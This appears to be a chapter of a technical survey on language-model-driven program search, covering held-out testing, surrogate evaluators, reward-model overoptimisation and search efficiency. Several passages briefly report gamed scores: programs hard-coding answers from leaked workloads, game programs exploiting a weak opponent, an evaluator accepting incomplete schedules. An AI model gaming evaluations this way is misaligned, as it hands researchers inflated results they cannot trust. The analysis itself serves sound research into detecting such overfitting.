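Held-out instances can reveal overfitting only to features of the search instances that they don't share. *OptiArena* (Peng and Wang, 2026) gave 12 language models five edits each to improve programs that play games. Each edited program played just three games before the system selected one. The selected program then played 50 games from the development openings, 50 from held-out openings and 50 under harder conditions.

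On Connect 4, the change in win rate from development to held-out openings ranged from a 14-percentage-point rise to a 10-point fall, and averaged zero across the 12 models. Differences that large are common by chance with 50 games, so there is no sign that the programs overfitted to the development openings.

Peng and Wang tested Connect 4 programs against an opponent that looks only a limited number of moves ahead. Because Connect 4 is solved, they could also check how often each program chose a perfect move. Five models produced programs that won more games than the starting program, but one of these five chose perfect moves less often than the starting program did, and two chose them equally often. Peng and Wang suggest that such programs may exploit the opponent's limited search. Testing on new openings can't expose this kind of overfitting if the opponent stays the same, just as testing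 a kernel on new inputs on the same GPU can't show that it is slow on another.

### Holding instances back

A final test on fresh instances is much more informative than the search scores because it evaluates only one program, chosen in advance. With N = 1, the formula's limit is 0.19 for 50 instances and 0.019 for 5,000. The advantage disappears if researchers use the result to change the program and then retest it on the same instances. It also depends on candidates being unable to read the held-out data, unlike the programs that used leaked workloads to hard-code their answers.

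Cheng and colleagues searched for policies for running jobs on cheap cloud machines that the provider can withdraw at any time. A job has to switch to full-price machines when it might miss its deadline. The search used 30% of the traces, which are records of when cheap machines were available, and the final test used all of them. The best policy increased average savings by 6% over the best published one.

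If the full set includes the traces used in the search, as its name suggests, this test is weaker than it could be, because a policy that gained 20% on those traces and nothing on the rest would also average 6%. Separate results for the unseen 70% would show whether the policy also improves on new traces.

In other experiments, Cheng and colleagues searched with only one pattern of machine availability, and the resulting policy did worse on unseen workloads. A more varied set of traces reduced the problem. They also varied how much feedback the model received on each candidate. Costs fell by 7.7% when the feedback included only the overall result, 13.0% when it also included the five worst cases, and 10.2% when it included a detailed breakdown of every trace. They attribute the smaller saving with the detailed breakdown to overfitting, although the longer prompts may also have made the model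 less effective.

The best policy has an advantage over FunSearch's packing rules because it sets some thresholds as it runs. It records how long cheap machines have stayed available and uses those times to decide when to switch. A region where cheap machines stay available for unusually short periods therefore gets different thresholds without another search.

Cheng and colleagues also recommend penalising long programs, to discourage hard-coded solutions. The formula supports this advice. At eight bits per character, there are about 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible programs of up to 200 characters. Any program of that length that the search produces is one of these, however the search responds to scores, so using that number for N gives a valid limit. With 5,000 instances, the limit is 0.33. For programs of up to 2,000 characters, it is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

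### Official tests in programming contests

AtCoder, a Japanese competition site, runs contests in which people write heuristics for hard optimisation problems. Contestants can develop their programs on public cases, but the final ranking comes from separate official tests. Farahbakhsh and colleagues ran four search systems on five past contests. All four systems used Claude Opus 5 and had the same model budget for each contest, between $120 and $200. The table shows where each system's program would have ranked among the original contestants.

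| Contest | OpenEvolve | EvoX | CORAL | AgentDiscover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHC006 | 1st | 4th | 1st | 1st |
| AHC012 | 5th | 9th | 1st | 1st |
| AHC015 | 15th | 4th | 4th | 1st |
| AHC025 | 37th | 21st | 2nd | 1st |
| AHC041 | 10th | 31st | 1st | 1st |

AgentDiscover's programs would also have won two other contests, AHC039 and AHC058. When Farahbakhsh and colleagues also counted programs that people submitted after the five contests in the table ended, AgentDiscover still ranked between first and fifth.

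AHC025 has the clearest comparison between public and official cases. Lower scores are better, and AgentDiscover's average on 50 public cases was 12.3% below CORAL's. Its lead held on the 5,000 official cases, where its total was 26% lower. On AHC006, the two systems were almost tied on the public cases, and CORAL scored 0.4% higher on the official ones. A small lead on the public cases is weak evidence of which program is better. Each system was also run only once, so another run could change the order.

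These were all past contests, so Claude Opus 5's training data may have included published solutions. That would make the comparison with the original contestants less fair. It would be less of a problem for testing whether the programs generalise, because even a copied method had to work on thousands of official cases that were not used in the search.

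## Can a cheap substitute replace an expensive evaluator?

Repeating measurements and adding test instances make a score more reliable but slower to obtain. When one evaluation takes hours or days, researchers often add a surrogate, which predicts the score in a fraction of the time. A surrogate can be a statistical model fitted to earlier results, a simulation on a coarser grid, or the first part of a long training run. The search scores many candidates with the surrogate and sends only the most promising ones to the real evaluator. The early tests in AlphaEvolve's evaluation cascade also screen out weak candidates before the full evaluation.

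Early results can also show which searches should get more computing time. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* that a search's early progress predicts its final result. They started several search systems on the same problem, stopped the weak runs and gave the remaining budget to the stronger ones. This worked better than using the whole budget on one randomly chosen system.

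### What screening can gain

Suppose the true scores and the surrogate's scores both follow normal distributions, and we measure each in standard deviations from its average. If their correlation is ρ, a candidate with surrogate score z has a true score of ρz on average. The highest of 1,000 surrogate scores averages about 3.24, as in the example with noisy timings. At a correlation of 0.5, the top candidate's true score averages 1.62. If we instead test 12 random candidates with the real evaluator, the best true score averages 1.63. So 1,000 surrogate tests and one real test yield about as good a candidate as 12 real tests.

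The table repeats the calculation for other correlations. The second column shows how often the surrogate puts two random candidates in the right order, where 50% is chance.

| Correlation | Pairs in the right order | True score of the surrogate's first choice | Real tests needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.65 | about 2 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.62 | about 12 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 2.59 | about 130 |
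| 0.9 | 86% | 2.92 | about 340 |

Testing more finalists helps a great deal, and more than screening more candidates does. At a correlation of 0.5, the best of the surrogate's top 20 averages about 2.85. Matching that without screening would take roughly 280 real tests. Screening a million candidates instead of 1,000 makes the surrogate's first choice as good as the best of about 80 real tests, up from 12.

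In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found experimentally that the expected true score can fall as a surrogate's score rises. They also show that if the surrogate's score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true score always rises with it, so more screening never does harm. Real surrogates must therefore have errors of another kind.

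### When the search leaves the data behind

A surrogate fitted to past results is most reliable for candidates similar to those already tested. A search tends to move away from these because it looks for candidates that score higher than anything seen before. It also favours any candidate that the surrogate overrates. If the correlation between surrogate and true scores falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the surrogate's first choice among 1,000 candidates has a true score that averages only 0.32 standard deviations above the mean. Testing two random candidates with the real evaluator and keeping the better one would give 0.56.

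Liu and colleagues demonstrated the failure with green fluorescent protein, using a published set of brightness measurements for its variants. They trained a surrogate on variants close to the natural protein and used it to guide a search through a wider range. As the search moved away from the training data, predicted fluorescence rose to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. Someone who saw only the predictions would have thought the search was going well. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) similarly argues that leaderboards can't show whether a gain comes from a better search or from the gap between a surrogate's score and true quality.

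Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022, using GPT-3 models. Their surrogates were reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting human judgements throughout the experiment would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "true" scores. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers. They then generated n answers to a prompt, picked the one that a small model scored highest, and checked its true score.

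The average gain in true score closely followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the language model's usual ones. The constant α sets how quickly true quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the surrogate's errors reduce that gain. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 1/4, for example, quality peaks when selecting from about 150 answers, and selecting from 24 million is no better than picking at random. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which retrains the language model to score well, they replaced βd with β ln d.

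Larger reward models and more training data both raised the true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. A penalty for moving away from the original language model had about the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

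*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, and fits the reinforcement-learning formula to them. These methods have no separate reward model, so over-optimisation doesn't require an explicit surrogate.

Gao and colleagues had no clear rule for how much optimisation is safe with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a limit K on d², the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of ln M and K. Once K exceeds about ln M, further optimisation adds nothing and may do harm. If the optimiser picks the best of n answers, n should therefore grow no faster than roughly in proportion to M.

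The rule also implies that gains grow slowly as data increases. When Aouad and colleagues increased M from 600 to 300,000, √(ln M) rose by only 40%. Their results clearly rule out gains proportional to M or √M, but hardly distinguish √(ln M), which explained 99.2% of the variation in the main experiment, from ln M, which explained 99.0%. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true scores, so the rule still needs testing with people. Aouad and colleagues also point to work that reduces over-optimisation by combining several reward models or by scoring uncertain answers cautiously.

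### Janus refits its surrogates as it searches

The reward models in these experiments stayed fixed while selection pushed against them. A search that runs some real evaluations can use the results to correct its surrogate. Janus, the system that Liu and colleagues built for slow evaluators, does this in five steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the problem and of the real evaluator, and writes surrogates as Python programs. These can contain equations, thresholds or rough simulations.
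2. Janus fits the adjustable numbers in each surrogate to the real results so far. It prefers surrogates that put the best candidates at the top, even if their predictions are less accurate elsewhere.
3. The language model writes new candidates from parents that have passed a real evaluation. Each new candidate gets a provisional score from the surrogates with the best record on similar programs.
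4. At regular intervals, Janus sends a candidate to the real evaluator. It favours high predicted scores but gives some weight to uncertainty and novelty, and it occasionally sends a candidate that no surrogate has ranked.
5. The real result alone decides whether the candidate can become a parent. Janus also uses it to update its trust in the surrogates that recommended the candidate, and refits all the leading surrogates after each batch of results.

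A wrong prediction can waste a real evaluation or leave a good candidate waiting, but it can't put a false score into the archive.

Writing surrogates as programs helps when there are few real results to learn from. In one test, surrogates had to predict how many computers can send data at once before a network starts losing packets, and each had only 12 simulations to learn from. A formula written by the language model was off by an average of 0.5 steps on the scale of sender numbers tested, compared with 2.125 for the best conventional model. The language model could use prior knowledge of networks, such as the fact that losses start abruptly once traffic exceeds capacity, which a conventional model has to infer from the 12 results.

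Liu and colleagues tested Janus on five tasks against a matching search without surrogates. The table shows how many real evaluations each search needed to reach 99% of the improvement that the search without surrogates eventually achieved.

| Task | What the real evaluator simulates | Without surrogates | Janus | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging a battery quickly | 30 cycles at each of three temperatures | 82 | 32 | 61.0% |
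| Managing a network queue | six 8-second runs, packet by packet | 222 | 100 | 55.0% |
| Sending two wavelengths of light to different outputs | light passing through the device, on a fine grid | 48 | 40 | 16.7% |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | a one-hour batch in three scenarios | 15 | 3 | 80.0% |
| Restocking perishable goods | 36 periods of 180 days | 29 | 5 | 82.8% |

The average reduction in evaluations is 59.1%, but this gives equal weight to the last two tasks, where even the search without surrogates needed fewer than 30 evaluations. Across all five tasks, the total fell from 396 evaluations without surrogates to 180 with Janus, a reduction of 54.5%. Janus also ended with better programs on every task, although each method had only three runs per task.

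A less suitable surrogate can be worse than none. Liu and colleagues also tried a standard statistical model that predicts a program's score from its similarity to programs already tested. On four of the five tasks, the search using this model ended with worse results than the search without surrogates. Similar programs can behave differently. For example, changing one threshold can turn a safe charging schedule into one that damages the battery.

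Updating the surrogates helped in both tasks where the researchers tested it. When Janus kept its original surrogates, the final improvement was 13% smaller on the network queue and 34% smaller on the light device. When it used one surrogate at a time instead of several, the improvement was 15% and 48% smaller. Janus used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many language-model tokens per real evaluation as the search without surrogates. This overhead is small when an evaluation takes hours, but it could outweigh the saving when one takes seconds.

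*Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (2026) describes another system in which a language model writes the scoring functions that guide a search. The schedule of experiments stays fixed, so the model can change how the system scores results but not which experiments it runs.

### Agents that build their own cheap tests

In October 2026, Shubham Agarwal and colleagues introduced DuoDiscover, a framework for agents that search with both cheap and expensive tests. In *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy*, published that November, Kon, Jain and colleagues (2026) adapted it into DuoArchitect, a system for processor design, where a full evaluation takes 10 to 100 times as long as on DuoDiscover's software problems. DuoDiscover ignores gains below 1% because they could be noise, but DuoArchitect can keep gains as small as 0.1% because the processor simulator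 is deterministic.

DuoArchitect's agents design prefetchers, which guess what data a processor will need next and load it into fast memory in advance. A design goes through up to three levels of testing:

| Level | Time per design | Designs tested in the main run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' own quick tests, called yardsticks | 1 second to 34 minutes | about 19,800 |
| Fixed search set | 2 to 3.6 hours | 1,521 |
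| Official evaluation | 25 to 28.5 hours | 22 |

The official evaluation uses about 3,000 core-hours per design, so running it on all 19,800 designs would have taken around 59 million core-hours. The whole project, which included several runs, used a little over 300,000.

Kon and colleagues chose the middle level by testing possible shortcuts on eight published prefetchers. Simulating each workload for a shorter time kept 26 of the 28 pairs of prefetchers in the same order as full-length runs. Simulating fewer workloads kept only 21 and changed the winner. But in the agents' quick tests of four processor cores working together, simulating two workloads at full length ranked the designs well, while short simulations ranked them poorly because the cores need time to fill their shared memory and start competing for it.

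Each agent starts with a yardstick, a test that simulates 56 workloads, and can change it freely. The agents produced 202 versions of the yardstick. Whenever an agent submits a design to the search set, the system reruns the agent's yardstick and logs whether the yardstick and the search set rank designs in the same order.

| Workloads in the yardstick | Speed compared with the search set | Pairs in the right order |
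|---|---|---|
| 56 | 3 times as fast | 86% (19 of 22) |
| 16–20 | 26 times | 77% (55 of 71) |
| 7–15 | 65 times | 57% (142 of 250) |
| 6 or fewer | 59 times | 50% (67 of 135) |

Four-fifths of the logged pairs came from yardsticks with 15 workloads or fewer, which ranked designs little better than chance. Agents that can choose their own tests may therefore make them too small. But the log probably understates how useful the yardsticks were, because it covers only submitted designs. Most of these had already done well on a yardstick, so they differed less from each other than the full 19,800 did. In 60 of the 69 cases where a yardstick predicted an improvement, the design also scored better on the search set. Good designs that were discarded because of a yardstick aren't in the log, so their number is unknown.

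The agents also used tests that needed little compute to decide what to build. One agent suspected that the processor was wasting time looking up where data is stored in memory. It changed its private copy of the simulator to make these lookups instant, and some workloads ran 7–19% faster. Further tests showed that keeping the lookup tables in each core's own cache would recover part of this gain, while keeping them in the shared cache would recover almost none. The agent then wrote a mechanism for the first option, which raised the search score by 1.24%. Instant lookups are impossible in a real processor, so this test would not work for scoring designs, but it helped the agent decide where to look for improvements.

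The final prefetcher sped up the official workloads by 9.2%, compared with 3.5% for the best human design and 3.9% for an earlier AI system. With smaller caches, it gained 14.0% on the four-core workloads used in the search and 12.0% on ones the search had never used, so most of the improvement carried over to new workloads. Kon and colleagues didn't run DuoArchitect without yardsticks, so it's unclear how much the yardsticks contributed to its success.

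### Predicting accuracy without training

Researchers who automate the design of neural networks have worked on this problem for years. Early systems for neural architecture search trained large numbers of candidate networks to measure their accuracy. Later systems trained a single large network that contained all the candidates as parts. This took less computation but could distort the candidates' ranking. *Zero-cost proxies* predict a network's accuracy before any training. One proxy, NASWOT, feeds a batch of images through the untrained network and measures how much its units' responses differ from image to image.

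These predictors can fail badly on unfamiliar designs. *Bi-EZP* (Lai, Lai and Liu, 2026) compares more than 20 of them on networks with known accuracies. One predictor, MeCo, ordered 87% of pairs correctly when the networks differed in how their parts were connected, but only 20% when they differed in layer size. Reversing its ranking would have been much more accurate in the second case.

Bi-EZP combines four such predictors. A language model writes programs that merge their scores, a conventional optimiser tunes the constants in each program, and the programs that best rank a separate set of networks are kept. On NATS-Bench, a benchmark of fairly uniform networks, these programs put 87–91% of network pairs in the right order. On five more varied families, they get 76–81% right, compared with 62–75% for counting the calculations each network performs and assuming that more is better.

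The method still requires training some networks, because it learns from networks whose accuracy is already known. Lai and colleagues used 1,000 such networks for each NATS-Bench task and 500 for each of the five families. They also fitted a separate program to each family, so the results don't show how well a program would work on a family it wasn't fitted to. Changing the images made little difference. A program fitted to one set of small photographs ranked 87% of pairs correctly on a different set, compared with 89% for a program fitted to that set.

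### What remains for physical experiments

All five of the "real" evaluators in the Janus tests are simulations. The battery evaluator combines two surrogates, a simulation of 30 cycles and a formula that then predicts how long the cell would last. Janus can correct its own surrogates against that result, but it cannot test whether a physical cell would behave differently.

Even if the reduction in evaluations on the battery task carried over to physical cells, the search would still be slow. At four days per early reading, 82 evaluations take 328 days on one tester, and 32 take 128. Collecting even 12 results to fit a first surrogate would take 48 days. Physical cells also vary, so some of those results would make the surrogate less accurate, whereas the simulated battery gives the same result every time.

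Laboratories can use cheap experiments as substitutes for expensive ones. In drug discovery, a computer can estimate how well a molecule fits its target, a quick laboratory test can measure its effect at one dose, and a slower one can measure its effect at many doses. Software can choose which molecule to test next and which of these tests to run, weighing each test's cost against its reliability.

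Robots can take over much of the laboratory work. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) describes an automated laboratory run by AI agents but notes that final validation still depends on real experiments. Neither robots nor surrogates can shorten the roughly 40 days it takes to run a battery through 1,000 cycles.

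## How few evaluations does a search need?

A search can also use a slow evaluator if it needs to score fewer candidates. Its *sample efficiency*, meaning how good a result it reaches with a given number of scored candidates, therefore limits how long each evaluation can take.

### Writing a candidate and scoring it

If writing a candidate takes compute w and scoring it takes compute e, a search with N candidates takes N(w + e) compute.

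In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), $20 paid for 500 to 800 rounds of ShinkaEvolve, an open-source search system, or about 2.5 to 4 cents per round. Suppose a candidate costs 4 cents to write, and an hour on one processor core also costs 4 cents. Most of the money then goes to writing candidates if each evaluation takes much less than a core-hour, and to scoring them if it takes much more.

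The table compares two hypothetical searches that reach the same result. One writes many candidates quickly, and the other spends 25 times as much on writing each one.

| Scoring one candidate takes | 2,000 candidates at 4 cents each to write | 100 candidates at $1 each to write |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $80 | $100 |
| 10 core-hours | $880 | $140 |
| 3,000 core-hours | $240,080 | $12,100 |

The last row matches the official processor evaluation in Kon and colleagues' prefetcher project. At that price, spending heavily on the language model makes sense if it avoids even a few evaluations. Scoring can also be expensive when the candidate is a way of using a language model, because the evaluator has to run that model on many test questions. Gideoni and colleagues put the typical cost at $1 to $10 per evaluation.

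### From millions of candidates to a hundred

The number of candidates per run has fallen by a factor of more than 10,000 since FunSearch. The last column shows how long each evaluation could take if the whole run had 10,000 machine-hours.

| Search | Candidates | Time per evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, one experiment | about 2,000,000 | 18 seconds |
| AlphaEvolve | thousands | up to 10 hours |
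| ShinkaEvolve, packing 26 circles | 150 | 67 hours |
| AgentDiscover, eleven standard tasks | at most 100 | 100 hours |

These searches worked on different problems, and a candidate now does more work than FunSearch's short functions did. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) reports a circle-packing program that places the circles in a spiral and then improves the layout with two optimisation methods. One scored candidate can therefore try many packings while it runs. AgentDiscover limits only submissions, so its agent can also run any number of trial experiments beforehand.

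Neither saving carries over directly to a slow evaluator. A program that designs battery charging schedules can't test thousands of real batteries while it runs, whereas checking a packing by computer is almost instant.

Human hints also reduce the number of evaluations a search needs. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing gives the best known total and suggests layouts and optimisation software. When Gideoni and colleagues used that prompt, all three runs reached the published result, but only one of three did with a prompt containing little expert knowledge.

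Lange and colleagues' search for a rule for training mixture-of-experts models is a better test of a slow evaluator. In these models, each piece of text passes through only a few of many small "expert" networks, and training needs a penalty that stops the model from neglecting some experts. Each evaluation trained a model with 556 million parameters on two billion tokens, so the search ran for only 30 iterations. It found an extra penalty term for experts that receive almost no text. The new rule also did consistently better than the standard one on a model about five times as large. Thirty iterations were enough here, but the search started from the standard rule, and improving a good design is easier than inventing one.

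### Choosing parents and rejecting near-copies

ShinkaEvolve tries to avoid spending evaluations on ideas it has already explored. It chooses a parent with probability proportional to

σ(λ(F − m)) × 1/(1 + n),

where F is the program's score, m is the median score, n is the number of offspring the program already has, and λ controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1. Suppose the best program has λ(F − m) = 2 and nine offspring. Its weight is 0.88/10, or 0.088. A program with the median score and no offspring has a weight of 0.5, so it is nearly six times as likely to become the next parent.

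Before each new program is scored, a novelty filter then compares it with earlier ones. An embedding model turns the code into a list of numbers, and programs with similar code get similar lists. If the similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, a language model checks whether the new program is meaningfully different. The filter adds work to the writing step but saves evaluations.

In Lange and colleagues' tests on circle packing, this way of choosing parents beat always building on the best program. Always building on the best program brought quick improvement, but then progress stalled. The similarity filter also helped substantially, while the language model's extra judgement added little.

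### Using small models for most edits

*LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) mainly reduces the cost of writing candidate programs. A small model makes about 90% of the edits, each a single targeted change to an existing program. At intervals, or when progress stalls, a larger model gets good programs from several families and must propose one that belongs to none of them. The archive starts with deliberately varied programs, including poor ones, and keeps only the best of each kind, so near-copies from the small model can't crowd out other ideas.

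LEVI had the best score on six of seven computer-systems problems. It spent $4.50 on most of them, while the published runs of other systems had budgets of $15 to $30 and used stronger models. Those runs may also have used different prompts and starting programs. In a controlled test with the same model and budget, LEVI passed the other systems' final scores on transaction scheduling within about 50 evaluations. This result is a weak basis for a general claim because the evaluator for that task accepted incomplete schedules in other researchers' runs.

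### Training the model on the problem itself

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduced TTT-Discover, which trains the model while it searches for a solution to a single problem, using the scores of its own attempts. A run has 50 training steps with 512 candidates each, or 25,600 in total, and costs about $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a search needs only one excellent candidate. Suppose one version of the model always scores 1, while another scores 2 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. Their averages are 1 and 0.2, so ordinary training favors the first. TTT-Discover instead raises the average of e^(βR), where R is the score and β controls how much the best attempts count. With β = 5, the averages are about 148 and 2,204, so TTT-Discover favors the second. The system adjusts β as it runs.

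The table compares three methods that used the same model, gpt-oss-120b, and the same number of candidates.

| Problem | OpenEvolve | Independent samples | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380965 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50719 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9449 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
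| GPU kernel used in protein folding (microseconds) | not reported | 9,220 | 2,198 |

Training helped most on the kernel, where TTT-Discover's program was four times as fast as the best independent sample. The comparison with OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, is less fair because OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many responses were cut off at the length limit.

TTT-Discover still needs a fast evaluator. At ten hours per evaluation, 25,600 candidates would take 29 years on one machine. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a form of training that takes less compute because it updates only a small model that suggests high-level changes, not the much larger model that writes the solutions.

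### Fewer candidates, more thought

AgentDiscover does more work per candidate, since its agent studies the archive and runs experiments before submitting anything. The model processes the whole session again on every call, so calls use more compute as the session grows. The agent also tends to stick to its earlier reasoning. Starting a fresh agent avoids both problems. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that after more than five candidates without progress, a restart made an improvement more likely and larger on average. However, the agents themselves often decided when to restart, so this wasn't a controlled comparison.

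They tested a second feature more carefully, a "meta agent" that reads the transcripts of past sessions and writes advice for the next agent. They copied transaction-scheduling runs at 15 points and continued each with and without the advice. The next agent beat the previous best within two candidates in 73% of cases with the advice and 33% without it. Two sessions later, the advised run was ahead in ten cases, level in two and behind in three.

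On the kernel-builder task, AgentDiscover reached 1,016 cycles with $25 of model use. The best of four other systems using the same model had reached 1,225 cycles for the same spending, and only 1,098 after $118. On eleven other tasks, with the same model and at most 100 submissions, AgentDiscover had the best result on seven and tied for the best on four. Each result comes from a single run. Running four agents at once found good solutions sooner, but not at a clearly lower cost.

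Ishibashi and colleagues also found that when circle-packing searches were limited to 40 million tokens, those with fewer candidates and longer reasoning about each one scored higher.

### Does evolution beat independent sampling?

The simplest alternative to evolution is independent sampling, in which the model never sees earlier results. It still needs an evaluator, but only to pick the best candidate.

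Researchers usually compare evolutionary search with independent sampling by giving each the same number of candidates. Oved and colleagues argued in October 2026 that this gives evolution far more computation. They replayed 600 logged runs, covering three search systems and five tasks, and counted tokens. Each evolutionary candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. Evolutionary prompts are longer because they include the program to be edited and part of the archive, both of which grow during the run.

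The table shows how much higher evolution's best score was than sampling's, after the researchers removed exploits. Each range covers the three search systems.

| Task | Lead with equal candidates | Lead with equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading points out in a triangle | 31–33% | 23–28% |
| Copying data between clouds | 2–6% | −1% to 5% |
| Packing circles in a square | 2–4% | 1–4% |
| Scheduling transactions | 3–4% | 2–4% |
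| Serving language models | 0% | 0% |

With equal tokens, evolution led by 5% or less on 12 of the 15 task-system pairs. The three larger leads were all on the triangle problem, where repeated edits to a good program kept improving it.

How much a percentage lead matters depends on the problem. AlphaEvolve's circle-packing record beat the previous one by about 0.04%, so a 4% lead on that problem is very large. The same lead might mean little on a problem where any working program scores well.

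The comparison also favours sampling because it stops early. Oved and colleagues had 8,000 samples per task, which used 28 to 48 million tokens, so they compared the methods only up to that point, about a fifth of the way through the evolutionary data. By then, sampling had nearly levelled off. The last doubling of samples added nothing on circle packing and less than 4% on every other task. Evolution was still improving, so its lead would probably have grown with a larger budget.

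An evaluator that used much of the budget would change the result further. Counting only tokens leaves out evaluation, which lets sampling test about six times as many candidates. Suppose each evaluation uses as much of the budget as 500,000 tokens. An evolutionary candidate then uses the equivalent of about 527,000 tokens and a sample about 505,000, so the same budget covers nearly equal numbers of each. The equal-candidates column becomes the fairer comparison, but even there evolution leads by 6% or less on four of the five tasks. A slow evaluator might also allow only 100 candidates instead of 8,000, and the lead could be quite different with so few.

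Results also depend on the language model. The main experiment used GPT-5 mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a similar pattern on the two mathematical tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, evolution's lead on the task of copying data between clouds rose to 53–59%. Across the three systems tasks, that lead averaged 30% with equal tokens.

Other researchers have found simple methods hard to beat. Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two of them. One samples programs independently, and the other shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores. On nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and the second method matched or beat it on six. On ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs each, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.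 They ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem, so some of those results may be luck.

Changing the problem's formulation made more difference than changing the search. On one inequality, every method improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Rewriting the evaluator to allow a wider class of functions let every method reach 0.3482.

In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built an agent that followed the steps of the scientific method, and it wrote a competitive program for finding patterns in DNA. He then followed a preregistered plan to test ten versions of the loop against single, independent attempts. Seven failed to beat the independent attempts, and the full system did worse than them while using seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version was a minimal loop that showed the model only the problem, the required interface and its last attempt, which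 suggests that some feedback helped but the elaborate procedure did not.

### Which search system is best?

Rankings of search systems can reverse when researchers run each system more times. In September 2026, Oved and colleagues compared each system's expected result from one run with its best from 40. On both the triangle problem and the problem of copying data between clouds, AdaEvolve led with one run and EvoX led with 40. A system with variable results can have a poor average but a very good best run, so the right choice depends on how many runs a researcher can do, which may be only one if the evaluator is slow.

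The best way to divide a budget among runs also depends on the search system. With about 800 candidates in total for the language-model serving task, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 candidates each, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22.

Gupta and colleagues tested 30 search strategies in July 2026, using four models on three mathematical problems and more than 3.1 million candidates. Their baseline always rewrites the best program so far. The most successful strategy did the same but picked a random earlier program 20% of the time. Its advantage looked significant on its own (p = 0.023), but not after correcting for the 30 strategies tested (p = 0.678). The complete OpenEvolve design, with its islands and varied archive, ranked last. Each strategy had only five runs per model and problem, so the study could have missed modest differences.

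### Better search or stronger models?

Gupta and colleagues' data also allow a comparison between changing the search and changing the model. The table shows the baseline's average percentage score when it keeps the best of five runs. The larger models had far fewer candidates per run.

| Problem | Qwen2.5-3B (1,600 candidates) | Qwen3-4B (1,600) | gpt-oss-20b (320) | gpt-oss-120b (160) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
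| Packing circles | 78.4 | 93.6 | 98.6 | 97.6 |
| Spreading points out in a triangle | 24.5 | 56.1 | 91.3 | 89.8 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 95.4 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 94.3 |

On the triangle problem, the largest model scored more than three times as high as the smallest while using a tenth as many candidates, but on the autocorrelation problem it scored slightly lower than the smallest. The best method of shifting effort between strategies during a search raised the overall average by only 1.4 percentage points, from 84.35 to 85.75. Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared 15 models on eight tasks and found that a model's ability to solve a problem without search correlates with its final result in a search.

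Erdős's overlap problem shows both effects. AlphaEvolve, with Gemini 2.0 models, had reached 0.380924 (lower is better). Independent samples from gpt-oss-120b beat that without evolution, which suggests that a newer model can replace much of the search. But a stronger model wasn't enough with few candidates. With Claude Opus 4.6 and a limit of 100 candidates, OpenEvolve reached only 0.38188, while AgentDiscover reached 0.38077, better than TTT-Discover's result from 25,600 candidates. Part of that gain may come from the agent's experiments, which didn't count toward the limit.

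Stronger models therefore probably explain more of the fall in candidate numbers than better rules for choosing parents do. The clearest gains from search design come from training the model on the problem and from letting an agent experiment before it submits. Experimenting also depends on the model, which has to plan useful experiments and write the code for them. Farahbakhsh and colleagues haven't tested AgentDiscover with different models on the same task, so it's unclear how much of its advantage would remain with a weaker one.

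## Can a language model judge what is worth discovering?

A more efficient search still needs a score to maximize, and some research questions don't have one. Some answers to "How does this neural network plan its moves?" are better than others, but nobody can write a program that ranks them reliably. Even when there is an obvious score, trying to increase it can lead the search away from the solution.

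If a robot has to reach the exit of a maze, an evaluator might score each control program by how close to the exit the robot stops. A program that leads the robot into a dead end beside the exit scores well. The only route to the exit first leads away from it, so programs that follow only the first part of that route score badly, and the search discards them.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) describes *novelty search*, which rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones and ignores their distance to the exit. In the maze, a candidate's score is the average distance from its stopping point to the nearest few recorded stopping points. Once many robots have stopped in the dead end, another robot that stops there scores almost nothing. On a hard maze, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while the same algorithm with the distance score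 found it in three.

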